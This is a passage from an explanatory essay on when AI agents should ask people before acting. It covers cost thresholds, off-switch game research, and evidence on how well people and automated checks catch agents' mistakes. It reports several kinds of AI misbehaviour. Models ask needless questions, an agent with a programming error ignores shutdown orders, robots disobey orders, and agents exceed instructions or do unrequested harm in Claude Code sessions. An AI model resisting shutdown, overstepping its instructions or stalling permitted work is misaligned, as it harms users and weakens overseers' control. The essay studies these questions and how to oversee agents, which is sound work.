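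Often no single estimate is the highest for every kind of error. In the example of the two Sams, one expert might worry more about the client seeing an unfinished draft, and another about the delay if the draft goes to the colleague by mistake. Wang and Tang proved that in such cases, under mild assumptions, the classifier with the best worst case is either the best one for a single estimate or the one with the best worst case over some pair of estimates. This makes the classifier much easier to find when there are many experts.

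Assuming the worst can also make an agent ask less. If the loss from asking is also unknown and could be as high as 40, assuming the worst lowers the threshold for acting from 0.998 to 0.96.

Jeffrey criticised a related rule from the statistician Abraham Wald, which assumes the worst about unknown probabilities. He thought it treated nature as a malevolent opponent, so that people with different values would each have to believe the world was arranged to frustrate them in particular. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but said nobody had explained when.

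He also noted that a scientist can't solve the problem of the doctor and the vet by always using the most demanding costs, because the decision would be wrong for everyone with lower costs. Suppose an agent is 99% sure about each of 1,000 folders, and a mistake really costs 10. An agent that assumes a cost of 1,000 will ask about all of them, at a cost of 2,000, to avoid an expected loss of 100. However, if a mistake really costs 1,000, the same questions avoid an expected loss of 10,000.

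### How much depends on the highest loss

Minimax regret and the worst-case rule require a maximum for L but no odds, and that maximum largely determines the answer. In the next table, c is still 2 and the lowest possible L is still 10.

| Highest possible L | Minimax regret threshold | Worst-case threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.964 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| 10,000 | 0.9996 | 0.9998 |

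When the maximum rises tenfold, the acceptable risk falls to about a tenth. It is hard to say what the most valuable folder in a company might be worth, but without some maximum, an agent following either rule would ask unless it was certain.

Averaging is less sensitive to remote possibilities. Suppose there is a 1% chance that L is 10,000, and the other 99% is split evenly between 10 and 1,000. The average rises from 505 to about 600, but the threshold rises only from 0.996 to 0.997. The effect is this small only if the 1% estimate is about right. If the chance is really 10%, the average is about 1,450 and the threshold is 0.9986.

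### Acting when every possible preference allows it

Sometimes an agent doesn't need to know what the user wants, because the same action is right whatever the answer. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) turn this into a rule. In one of their examples, an agent helps a group choose an apartment but doesn't know how the group would rank two of the considerations. If the same apartment is best under either ranking, the agent should choose it without asking.

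The agent considers every complete set of preferences that fits what it has been told, and finds the acceptable actions under each. If at least one action is acceptable under every set, the agent takes it. If each set allows some action but no action is acceptable under all of them, the agent asks about the preference that makes the difference. If no action is acceptable under any set, for example because no apartment meets the group's budget and commute, asking about preferences won't help, and the agent should propose the permitted change to the requirements that the group would mind least.

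Li and colleagues tested four models on 4,320 tasks of this kind, which involved allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching people into stable pairs. Each task was paired with another that had the same kind of uncertainty. The model should act in one and intervene in the other, by asking a question or proposing a change. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of tasks, but got both tasks right in only 85.6% of pairs. Needless interventions made up 303 of its 321 errors and 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors.

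The models did better when the prompt specified what an answer had to contain, and better still when it also required evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. In a comparison on half of the tasks, these two changes together raised the share of pairs that Astra got right from 85.7% to 95.2%, and Claude's share from 74.1% to 88.7%. Models may therefore ask some needless questions because they don't check whether the answers to them would matter.

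Needless interventions were far more common than missed ones, but they didn't necessarily do more harm. If each needless intervention does 2 units of harm and each missed one does 1,000, Astra's 303 needless interventions did 606 units of harm and its 18 missed ones did 18,000. An accuracy score counts each as one error, which amounts to judging them equally harmful.

The rule works well in these tasks because each one states the possibilities exactly. The preference tasks, for instance, hide a single comparison, which leaves only two possible rankings. In the storage example, deleting the folder is acceptable if it is abandoned but not if another team needs it. The possibility that another team needs it, however unlikely, prevents the agent from deleting the folder without asking. An operator could tell the agent to ignore possibilities less likely than 1%, but that amounts to setting a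 threshold of 99%, and the operator would need a reason to choose that figure.

### Limiting mistakes and questions directly

An operator could also limit how often the agent errs or asks, without estimating the costs. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, developed a method like this for two-class classifiers that can decline to classify doubtful cases. The user sets a separate limit on the share of each class that the classifier may decline. Within those limits, the method tries to make the classifier as good as possible at telling the classes apart.

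The separate limits matter when one class is rare. In a dataset about abalone, a kind of shellfish, about 8% of cases were positive. An earlier method, which limited only the overall share of declined cases, declined 30% of the positive cases when its limit was 10%. Guan and colleagues' method declined 9% of them. A storage agent with a single limit on its questions could similarly ask about most of one small team's folders and very few of everyone else's.

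Setting these limits can still depend on costs, however. When Guan and colleagues assumed that errors on the positive class were worse, they set a lower limit for that class. In another experiment, their method had a lower total cost more often than a method that uses costs. But they took the limits for their own method from the average rates at which the cost-based method had declined cases, so the experiment didn't show that their method could find suitable limits without costs.

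In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to agents, which can get help from people or from tools such as a database. Their agent seeks help as rarely as possible, subject to a limit on missed help. If the limit is 10%, the agent may go without help in at most one in ten of the cases where help would have materially improved the result. They proved that the best policy is to seek help when the probability that it would improve the result exceeds a threshold.

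The agent doesn't know that probability, and it can learn whether help mattered only by getting help. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm scores each case and seeks help when the score is above a cut-off, as well as in a small random share of the other cases. If a random check shows that help mattered, the algorithm lowers the cut-off a good deal, so the agent seeks help more often. If help mattered in a case already above the cut-off, the algorithm raises the cut-off slightly. With high probability, the share of missed help ends up at or near the limit after enough cases where help mattered, whatever kinds of cases the agent meets.

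The researchers tested the algorithm with three older models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household robot plans and mathematics. They limited the rate of missed help to the rate each model had when deciding for itself. The versions that learned to predict the value of help from a task's text sought help less often than the model alone in all 12 combinations of model and task. A version that relied only on the model's stated confidence sometimes sought help more often.

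Kiyani and colleagues give every request for help the same weight and count every missed chance of a material improvement as one error. Their limit on these errors would therefore treat losing a team's research and losing a few screenshots as equally bad. Someone also has to decide what counts as material and what the limit should be.

### The costs behind a limit

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared three aims for a classifier that can decline cases: minimising the total cost of errors and declined cases, classifying as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate below a limit, and minimising the error rate while classifying at least a given share of cases. They proved that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which is to classify a case only if its expected loss is below a threshold. So an operator who chooses a limit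 on the error rate also chooses a threshold, and with it a ratio between the cost of a mistake and the cost of a question.

The ratio may not be the one the operator would have chosen. Suppose an operator allows at most 1% of an agent's unprompted deletions to be wrong, and the agent deletes as many folders as it can within that limit. It reviews 1,000 folders on Monday and another 1,000 on Tuesday.

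| Confidence | Folders on Monday | Deleted without asking | Folders on Tuesday | Deleted without asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.8% | 600 | 600 | 100 | 100 |
| 98% | 300 | 300 | 900 | 80 |
| 90% | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

On both days, the agent expects exactly 1% of its deletions to be wrong. But on Monday it has so many easy cases that it can delete 20 folders at 90% confidence and still keep to that rate, which makes sense only if a mistake is no more than ten times as bad as a question. On Tuesday, it asks about most of the folders at 98% confidence, which makes sense only if a mistake is at least 50 times as bad. The value of the folders hasn't changed. With a fixed c of 2 and an average L of 505, the agent would delete only the folders at 99.8% on both days.

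The same deletions look quite different under a limit on missed help. If the people it asks always catch the mistakes, the agent misses 53% of the chances to prevent a wrong deletion on Monday and 10% on Tuesday. An operator who was comfortable with a 1% error rate might be alarmed to learn that the agent missed more than half of the preventable mistakes on Monday.

This is Rudner's point about significance levels. The operator who picks 1% has judged how bad a mistake is, perhaps without noticing. Calculating the cost ratio that the limit implies makes that judgement explicit. If, on Monday, the operator thinks losing another team's files is far more than ten times as bad as a question, the limit is too loose for that day's folders.

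A limit makes more sense when it reflects a real shortage. If people have time to answer only 50 of the agent's questions a day, and all the folders are equally valuable, the agent should ask about the 50 it is least sure of. On Monday, it would be 90% confident about each of those folders, so asking would prevent about five wrong deletions. On Tuesday, it would be 98% confident about each, so asking would prevent about one. Each question takes up time that could have gone to another, so its cost is higher on Monday, when the other question would be more likely to prevent a wrong deletion.

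## Learning people's costs by asking and observing

An operator who doesn't know how much people lose from mistakes and questions can ask them or watch what they do. Few people could put a number on the loss of a folder, but many could say how sure an agent should be before it deletes one without checking. That threshold is 1 − c/L, where c is the loss from a question and L is the loss from an error, so L is c divided by the risk of error the person accepts. If someone wants 95% confidence and loses 3 per question, their loss from an error is 3/0.05, or 60.

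The inferred error cost is very sensitive to the user's answer. With the same c, a threshold of 90% implies an error cost of 30, 99% implies 300 and 99.9% implies 3,000. Few people have a settled view on whether 99% or 99.9% is right. A user who distrusts the agent's confidence figures may also demand 99% when 95% would be enough if the figures were accurate, and the operator would then mistake distrust for a high error cost.

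### Thresholds in medicine

Doctors often have to choose between treating a patient, running a test first and doing nothing. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. The doctor should do nothing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test if it is in between.

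Suppose treating a sick patient brings a gain of 9, treating a healthy one brings a loss of 1, and running a perfectly accurate test brings a loss of 0.3. The test is worth running once the probability of disease exceeds 0.3/9, or about 3%. Above 70%, treating without testing is better, because the expected loss from treating a healthy patient is then below 0.3. This upper threshold is the same as the agent's threshold, 1 − c/L, with the test in place of the question.

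Other researchers have inferred how people weigh the two kinds of error from the thresholds they choose. If no test is available, the doctor in this example should treat at any probability above 10%. A doctor who names 10% as their threshold therefore implies that a useful treatment does nine times as much good as an unnecessary one does harm. *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that this ratio is typically subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients.

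*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a method that deals with this variation by comparing policies across a range of thresholds. Each policy's net benefit is the number of correct treatments minus a penalty for each unnecessary one. The penalty is the odds at the threshold, so at 10%, nine unnecessary treatments cancel out one correct one. Researchers plot the net benefit of each prediction model alongside that of treating everyone and treating no one.

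They still have to choose the range. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* used thresholds from 5% to 20%. These are above the usual rate of bleeding after tonsil surgery, 0.8% to 3.5%, but below the point where the researchers thought it would be unreasonable not to intervene.

The same calculation can help an operator choose between agents. Each correct deletion without asking saves one question. Each wrong one causes a loss of L but also saves a question, so its net loss is L − c. In the fictional example below, 950 of 1,000 folders are abandoned. A bold agent deletes 800 folders without asking, 15 of them wrongly, and a cautious agent deletes 500, 2 of them wrongly. The figures are the net benefit over always asking, measured in questions saved.

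| User's threshold | Delete everything | Bold agent | Cautious agent | Always ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 750 | 725 | 490 | 0 |
| 95% | 0 | 500 | 460 | 0 |
| 98% | −1,500 | 50 | 400 | 0 |
| 99.8% | −24,000 | −6,700 | −500 | 0 |

(In medicine, a model's cut-off usually moves with the threshold. These agents keep theirs fixed.)

The bold agent is the best choice for any threshold from 83% to 95%. An operator whose users' thresholds all fall in that range doesn't need to know their costs more precisely. If some users want 90% and others want 99%, the operator should let them have different settings.

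### Asking only what would change the choice

In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) studied software that chooses a product configuration for a user whose preferences it knows only as ranges. The software finds the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, asks a question that narrows one of the ranges, and recalculates. It stops when that regret is low enough.

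For example, an agent might be 95% sure that a folder is abandoned and have to choose between deleting it, moving it to the trash and asking the user. It has learned from earlier conversations that the user would lose 100 to 500 if the folder were gone for good. If the agent wrongly moved it to the trash, the user would lose 10 to 50 before getting it back. A question would cause a loss of 1 to 4. The agent multiplies the first two ranges by the 5% chance of a mistake.

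| Option | Lowest expected loss | Highest expected loss | Largest possible regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete | 5 | 25 | 24.5 |
| Move to trash | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Ask about the folder | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |

Moving the folder to the trash has the smallest possible regret. The regret reaches 1.5 if the expected loss from moving it to the trash is 2.5 and the loss from asking is only 1.

The agent knows least about the cost of losing the folder for good, but asking about it would not change the agent's choice. Deleting has an expected loss of at least 5, more than the worst case for either of the other options. It is more useful to find out whether an interruption would cost the user more than 2.5. If it would, the trash is certainly the best option and the agent can stop.

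If an interruption would cost less than 2.5, the trash is still the safest choice, with a possible regret of 1.5. The agent could then find out whether a wrong move to the trash would cost more than 30. If not, the possible regret falls to 0.5. If so, the agent should switch to asking about the folder, which now has a possible regret of 1, compared with 1.5 for the trash.

These questions about preferences also take up the user's time. They aren't worth asking for one folder, because together they can reduce the user's loss by at most 1.5 and each question adds at least 1. They are worth asking if the answers will apply to hundreds of folders. Boutilier and colleagues point out more generally that finding the best option may take more effort from the user than the improvement is worth.

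They compared several ways of choosing questions. Always narrowing the widest range had the best theoretical guarantees, but asking about whatever was relevant to the current best option worked much better in practice. They concede that people often consider minimax regret too cautious, but reply that a few well-chosen questions usually make the possible regret very small, so the caution does little harm.

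Wang and Boutilier also tried to reduce regret with as few questions as possible, using standard gambles, in which a person chooses between a certain outcome and a risky one. An agent might ask, "Would you rather answer a question every time, or accept a 2% chance of losing the folder?" Someone who prefers the question considers losing the folder more than 50 times as bad as answering, so their threshold is above 98%. Making this choice is probably easier than giving a percentage.

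### Learning from people's decisions

People may not know how much risk they would accept until they face a real decision. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) worked out when an observer can infer a person's costs from their decisions. Inferring costs this way is called inverse decision theory.

Obvious decisions reveal almost nothing about people's priorities. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who tested negative for a dangerous disease on a perfectly accurate test, however much they feared an outbreak. But if the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people who care more about public health will choose quarantine at a lower probability of disease than people who care more about freedom of movement.

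The same applies to a user who clears out old folders by hand, deleting some without checking and messaging a colleague about others. If she deletes a folder that is certainly junk and checks one that is certainly in use, her threshold for deleting without checking could be anywhere. If she checks a folder that is 93% likely to be junk on the evidence, but deletes another at 96%, her threshold is between those figures. If checking costs her 2, her error cost is between about 29 and 50.

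Laidlaw and Russell proved how many decisions an observer needs. To estimate a threshold to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see

log(2/δ) / (dε)

decisions, where log is the natural logarithm and d measures how densely the person's decisions cluster around the threshold. Suppose 2% of a user's decisions fall within two percentage points above her threshold and another 2% within two points below it. An observer then needs about 185 decisions to estimate the threshold to within two points with 95% probability. If only a tenth as many fall that close, the observer needs about 1,850. They also proved that no method can do much better in general, and that if every decision is obvious, no amount of data is enough.

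Even a good estimate of the threshold can leave L uncertain. If the estimate is 95%, give or take two percentage points, and a question costs 3, L could be anything from 43 to 100.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows how likely each choice was to be right, given what the person knew. An operator who sees only that a user deleted a folder doesn't know whether she was 90% sure that deleting it was right or had just spoken to its owner. The theorem also assumes that people minimise their expected loss, and Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that real people often don't. Approvals that users click through out of habit are therefore poor evidence of the users' loss functions.

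An observer can still infer a person's costs from their decisions when the person makes some kinds of mistake. For example, an emergency doctor might use only blood pressure and heart rate to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the observer knows which facts the doctor ignores, they need to see about as many decisions as they would if the doctor ignored nothing. If they don't know, they may need many more, because halving the error in the estimated costs can take four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. If the observer knows only that a person's decisions are nearly optimal, even unlimited data won't reveal the exact costs.

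Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating separate thresholds for different groups, for example to see whether a doctor requires stronger evidence before treating uninsured patients. An operator could likewise estimate separate thresholds for a user's own folders and for shared ones. If the user is as willing to delete other people's files as her own equally valuable ones, she may be treating their losses like her own. If she requires much less certainty before deleting theirs, she either gives their losses little weight or doesn't know about them. The operator can't tell which from her decisions, and can infer from them only what the folders are worth to her, not to their owners.

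### The off-switch argument

An agent can also leave the decision to the person instead of estimating their costs. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that an agent that wants to help someone, but isn't sure what they want, can have good reason to let them veto its actions.

In their model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, a rational human lets it go ahead if the action is good for her and switches it off if the action is bad. Waiting is therefore never worse for her than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost certain that the action is good.

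Suppose an action is worth 10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the agent instead waits for the user's decision, and she is well informed and can veto the action, she allows it only when it is worth 10, so waiting is worth 6 on average.

Now suppose the action also causes a third party a loss of 15 whenever it goes ahead, and the user ignores this.

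| Choice | Value to the user | Value including the third party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | 2 | −13 |
| Let the user decide | 6 | −3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Letting the user decide is better than acting at once, because she blocks the action 40% of the time. But each time she approves it, she gains 10 and the third party loses 15, so doing nothing would be better than either. An agent that cares only about the user's preferences would never notice this, because the veto works perfectly for her.

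The user would veto the action and protect the third party if she gave the third party's loss a weight of more than two thirds, because she would then count it as more than 10. The veto would also produce a good result overall if the third party's loss were only 5, since waiting would then be worth 3. So the argument shows that an agent should defer to someone whose own losses are at stake, but it doesn't establish whether that person will protect anyone else. The model contains only one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave adding a second to future work.

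### Mistaken people and mistaken agents

The argument also requires the person to judge well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. In the example above, if the user makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e to her. Waiting is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4, the agent's own chance of being wrong. An agent that is 95% sure should defer only if the user is wrong less than 5% of the time.

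In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) shows that even a very small error rate can make acting better than asking. In his example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and letting Alice decide is worth 40.5 if her answers are perfectly reliable. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, for example because Rob mishears her, Rob should book without asking.

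Learning Alice's answer still can't make Rob's choice worse in this example, as long as he may ignore it. At an error rate of 2%, he would book the hotel whatever she said. That is sensible if he had good reasons for his initial confidence, but he would be just as willing to overrule her if he had started with a strange view of what people like. Neth points out that the off-switch argument was attractive because designers can't specify human preferences correctly, but it depends on giving the agent sensible beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

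Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, made a similar objection about programming errors. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In one example, an agent has a 10% chance of a sign error that makes it value something harmful. In half of those cases the error matters, and the agent ignores an order to shut down and causes a loss of 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the maximum possible gain of 2. Programming the agent to obey every shutdown order makes an average gain of 0.9 possible, although a faulty agent might still avoid situations where a human could give the order.

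A reward function that leaves out third parties' losses contains an error of this kind. Making the agent less certain about what its user wants won't correct the error, because other people bear the missing losses.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) compares robots that follow every order with robots that infer what the human wants and sometimes disobey. If humans make mistakes, a robot with an accurate model of their preferences does better by inferring. But a robot whose model omits something the human cares about disobeys too often, and can do worse than one that always follows orders. For example, an agent with no concept of shared ownership might treat "leave that folder alone" as a mistake by a user who usually likes things tidy. As a safeguard, the paper proposes that a robot obey its first several orders and check whether its model would have led it to do the same.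 If the model would often have led it to act differently, the robot should keep obeying.

Sometimes the agent knows something that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

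| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks without saying which code it has, the user should approve only if she has version 2.0, and the average result is 1. The agent can raise the average to 1.75 by running the older code at once, since the worst result is −1, and asking only about the newer code, which could crash her computer. Garber and colleagues also show that if the agent can tell the user everything it has observed, she can safely make every decision. An agent that asks for permission should therefore say what it knows, including any sign that the files belong to somebody else.

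The original argument also assumes asking has no cost. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines what happens when asking has a cost and when the game lasts more than one round. In the example with payoffs of 10 and −10, waiting is better than acting immediately only if the user's decision costs less than 4.

### Estimating the losses of people who are absent

None of these methods works well for third parties who never deal with the agent. Even the simple question about thresholds fails, because people who lose nothing when the agent asks will always want it to ask.

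A survey could instead ask people what they would give up to avoid the loss, such as how many hours they would spend to keep the folder. This gives an estimate from the people who would be harmed. However, strangers on the internet are much harder for an operator to survey than other teams in a company, and people who expect the agent to use their answers may exaggerate. A survey average can also hide the cases that matter most. If 990 folders are worth 10 each and ten are worth 40,000 each, the average is about 410, which is far too high for most folders and far too low for the ten valuable ones.

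The operator could also observe how the other team treats its own files. If its members check with one another unless they are 99.5% sure that a folder is junk, and each check is a loss of 2 to them, they implicitly value a folder at 400. This estimate is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer. But it assumes that the team knows what its folders contain, and that losing one to a stranger's agent is no worse than losing one to a colleague's mistake.

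A proxy could also speak for third parties, such as a storage administrator who represents every team. Unlike a survey, a proxy can consider the particular folder. But the proxy may know little about it, and one who works for the operator has a reason to underestimate the loss. In the off-switch example, a proxy with a veto would prevent the third party's loss of 15, but might also block an action that would bring the user a gain of 100 and the third party a loss of 1. To avoid this, the proxy could estimate the loss and leave the agent to weigh it against the user's gain, perhaps with a veto reserved for grave harm.

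One advantage of using insurance prices is that an insurer loses money if it underestimates the harm. If it charges 6 units to cover a deletion with a 2% chance of going wrong, it expects to pay at most 300 units per mistake, and probably less, because the price also covers expenses and profit. But that figure includes only what victims can claim under the policy, so it leaves out harm they can't trace to an agent.

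Compensation awarded by courts has the same fault, and it also comes only after people have suffered the harm. It can reflect a victim's income as well as the seriousness of the injury, since someone who earns more loses more pay. Past payments may still be a reasonable guide to the harm from damaged files or a cancelled booking, but not from a danger to someone's life.

Rough estimates can be enough to decide whether to ask, even when they disagree. Suppose the other team's loss in the storage example is estimated at 150 from insurance prices and 600 from a survey. With the principals' losses included, the thresholds for acting without asking are about 98.6% and 99.6%, so an agent that is 97% sure should ask in either case.

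## What a person's answer is worth

Asking a question often doesn't prevent the mistake. The user may not know whose folder it is, or may click "yes" without reading. The threshold rule as stated so far doesn't account for these cases.

The catch rate, r, is the share of the agent's mistakes that the person asked would stop. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is still (1 − p)L. If it asks, the question costs c and the person lets through a share 1 − r of the mistakes, so the expected loss is c + (1 − r)(1 − p)L. Acting is at least as good when

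(1 − p)L ≤ c + (1 − r)(1 − p)L

Collecting the terms in L gives r(1 − p)L ≤ c. The left-hand side is what the question saves. Rearranging gives:

p ≥ 1 − c/(rL)

When r is 1, this is the earlier rule. A lower r lowers the threshold because asking helps less. If the person also stops some correct actions, c should include the resulting loss.

The catch rate, r, affects the user's threshold much more than the other team's. In the storage example, the user's loss is 2 for a question and 20 for a mistake. The user's threshold is 0.90 when r is 100%, 0.80 when r is 50% and zero when r is 10%, so a user who catches one mistake in ten gains nothing from questions. The other team's threshold stays at 1 for any r above zero.

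### Answers that can be wrong either way

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) proves a related result for agents that remember their users' preferences. Suppose an agent has recorded that a user likes detailed technical explanations, and then reads that the user now wants short summaries with no code. The user may have changed their mind, or an attacker may have planted the sentence in a document. The agent can decide for itself which of these happened, or ask the user.

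In the theorem, a mistake costs 1, a question costs κ, and the answer is wrong with probability ε whichever explanation is true. An agent that asks and follows the answer therefore has an expected loss of κ + ε. If it decides for itself, its expected loss is its own chance of error, e. It should ask only when

e > κ + ε

If a question costs 0.02 and 5% of answers are wrong, the agent should ask only when it is less than 93% sure. The catch-rate formula with r at 95% gives a threshold of about 98%. The theorem's threshold is lower because wrong answers can also overturn correct decisions. Hossain and colleagues point out that an agent could do better by weighing the answer against its own evidence instead of following it outright.

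The theorem requires both kinds of wrong answer to be equally likely, which doesn't describe permission prompts well. Someone who approves nearly everything will almost never stop a correct action but will miss most bad ones. The catch-rate formula fits that person better. Hossain and colleagues also say that their theorem is not evidence of how accurate people's answers are.

### Approvals in Claude Code

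Anthropic published the most detailed data on people's answers in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts in Claude Code by default. Users approve 97% of the prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people aren't reading, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were fine. Plans may also get more rejections because they contain more to disagree with. But many users clearly no longer want to review commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

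To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did nothing dangerous, since only the text was different.)

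The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester approved. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands the check allowed, so a person reviewing only those 116 would have stopped about 5% of them.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, though some of the drop may have another cause. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been readier to approve commands from the start. The automated check stopped about the same share throughout.

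Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users mostly chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be working on riskier systems. The safety systems may also have flagged different kinds of session in the two modes.

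### How far the 13.6% applies

Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial interest in showing that fewer prompts would be safe. The testers also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. People may read more carefully when a command could destroy their own work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The planted commands also differed from a misread request in that they were visibly dangerous. An agent that misreads "cancel my job" proposes an ordinary-looking command that names the wrong job. The user might catch that more easily, since they know which job they meant, but they would probably catch it less often if the only sign of trouble was that the job belonged to someone else.

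The automated check does worse on real cases too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In those misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably worse for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and says it shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

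Evidence from outside the company also suggests that scrutiny declines, though less starkly. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

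Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but better code would also bring more approvals and fewer comments. They had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the study. Even the final approval rate was far below 97%, so people who review code may not behave like people who answer permission prompts.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports, from a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, that some lapses are hard to correct because users don't notice them. A user who sincerely says they read every prompt may therefore be wrong, so an operator should measure r instead of asking people to estimate it.

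### A low catch rate is not a reason to act

In the storage example, an agent that is 95% sure has an expected loss of 23.5 from deleting the folder, counting everyone's losses. Asking a question adds a loss of 3. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the question reduces the expected loss by 3.2 and is just worth asking, but with a rate of 5% the reduction is only 1.2 and it isn't. The break-even rate is 12.8%, which is well within the sampling error of Anthropic's figure, so even someone who took the study at face value couldn't tell whether the agent should ask.

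The formula compares only two options, so it would be a bad mistake to conclude from it that an agent with an inattentive user should delete the folder. The next table adds two options from earlier: moving the folder to the trash for 30 days, and messaging the other team and waiting a day. The last row assumes that the team answers correctly.

| Choice at 95% confidence | Expected loss |
| --- | --- |
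| Delete without asking | 23.5 |
| Ask a user who catches every mistake | 3 |
| Ask a user who catches 13.6% | 23.3 |
| Ask a user who catches 5% | 25.3 |
| Move to the trash without asking | 3.25 |
| Message the other team and wait | 5 |

When the catch rate r is low, deleting the folder and asking the user are both poor choices. Moving the folder to the trash is far better than either, and the agent could also leave it alone if keeping it does little harm. A low r is a reason to find another safeguard, and it justifies acting only when the alternatives would do more harm than the expected mistake.

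An automated check is one such safeguard. If it caught 89% of wrong deletions, it would cut the expected loss from 23.5 to 2.6, not counting any loss from correct deletions it blocked. But nobody has shown that it would catch 89% of deletions like this one. The check in Anthropic's earlier article reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, which may contain no sign that another team needs the folder.

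### Saving people's attention

An operator can also try to raise r. If fatigue explains the drop from 17% to 5%, each routine prompt takes time and also makes the next prompt less likely to work. The question about the folder saves 4.0 units at a catch rate of 17%, but only 1.2 units after 50 routine prompts.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 actions, from harmless to destructive. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable for a fixed number of reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When that fixed number was 25, the best policy sent the reviewer 64% of the actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when the reviewer was sent every action. The simulation assumes fatigue, so it can't show how quickly real people tire, but it shows how asking about every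 action can be less safe than asking about fewer.

### Showing what a command would do

People also miss mistakes because the prompt doesn't contain the information they need. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine whatever the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and files. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval.

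Paying closer attention to such a prompt wouldn't help. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The same short command deletes only the build files in one project, but deletes the source code and its history in another.

The Caper system first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. A second model then reads a short report of what changed. If it approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

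The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, each paired with a harmless version that looked identical. Without the report, the approving model kept harm to 17.6% of the dangerous tasks only by blocking 61.8% of the harmless versions. With the report, those figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. In a broader test of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper and 14.8% with Claude Code's automated check, which the researchers ran with a different model from the one Anthropic uses.

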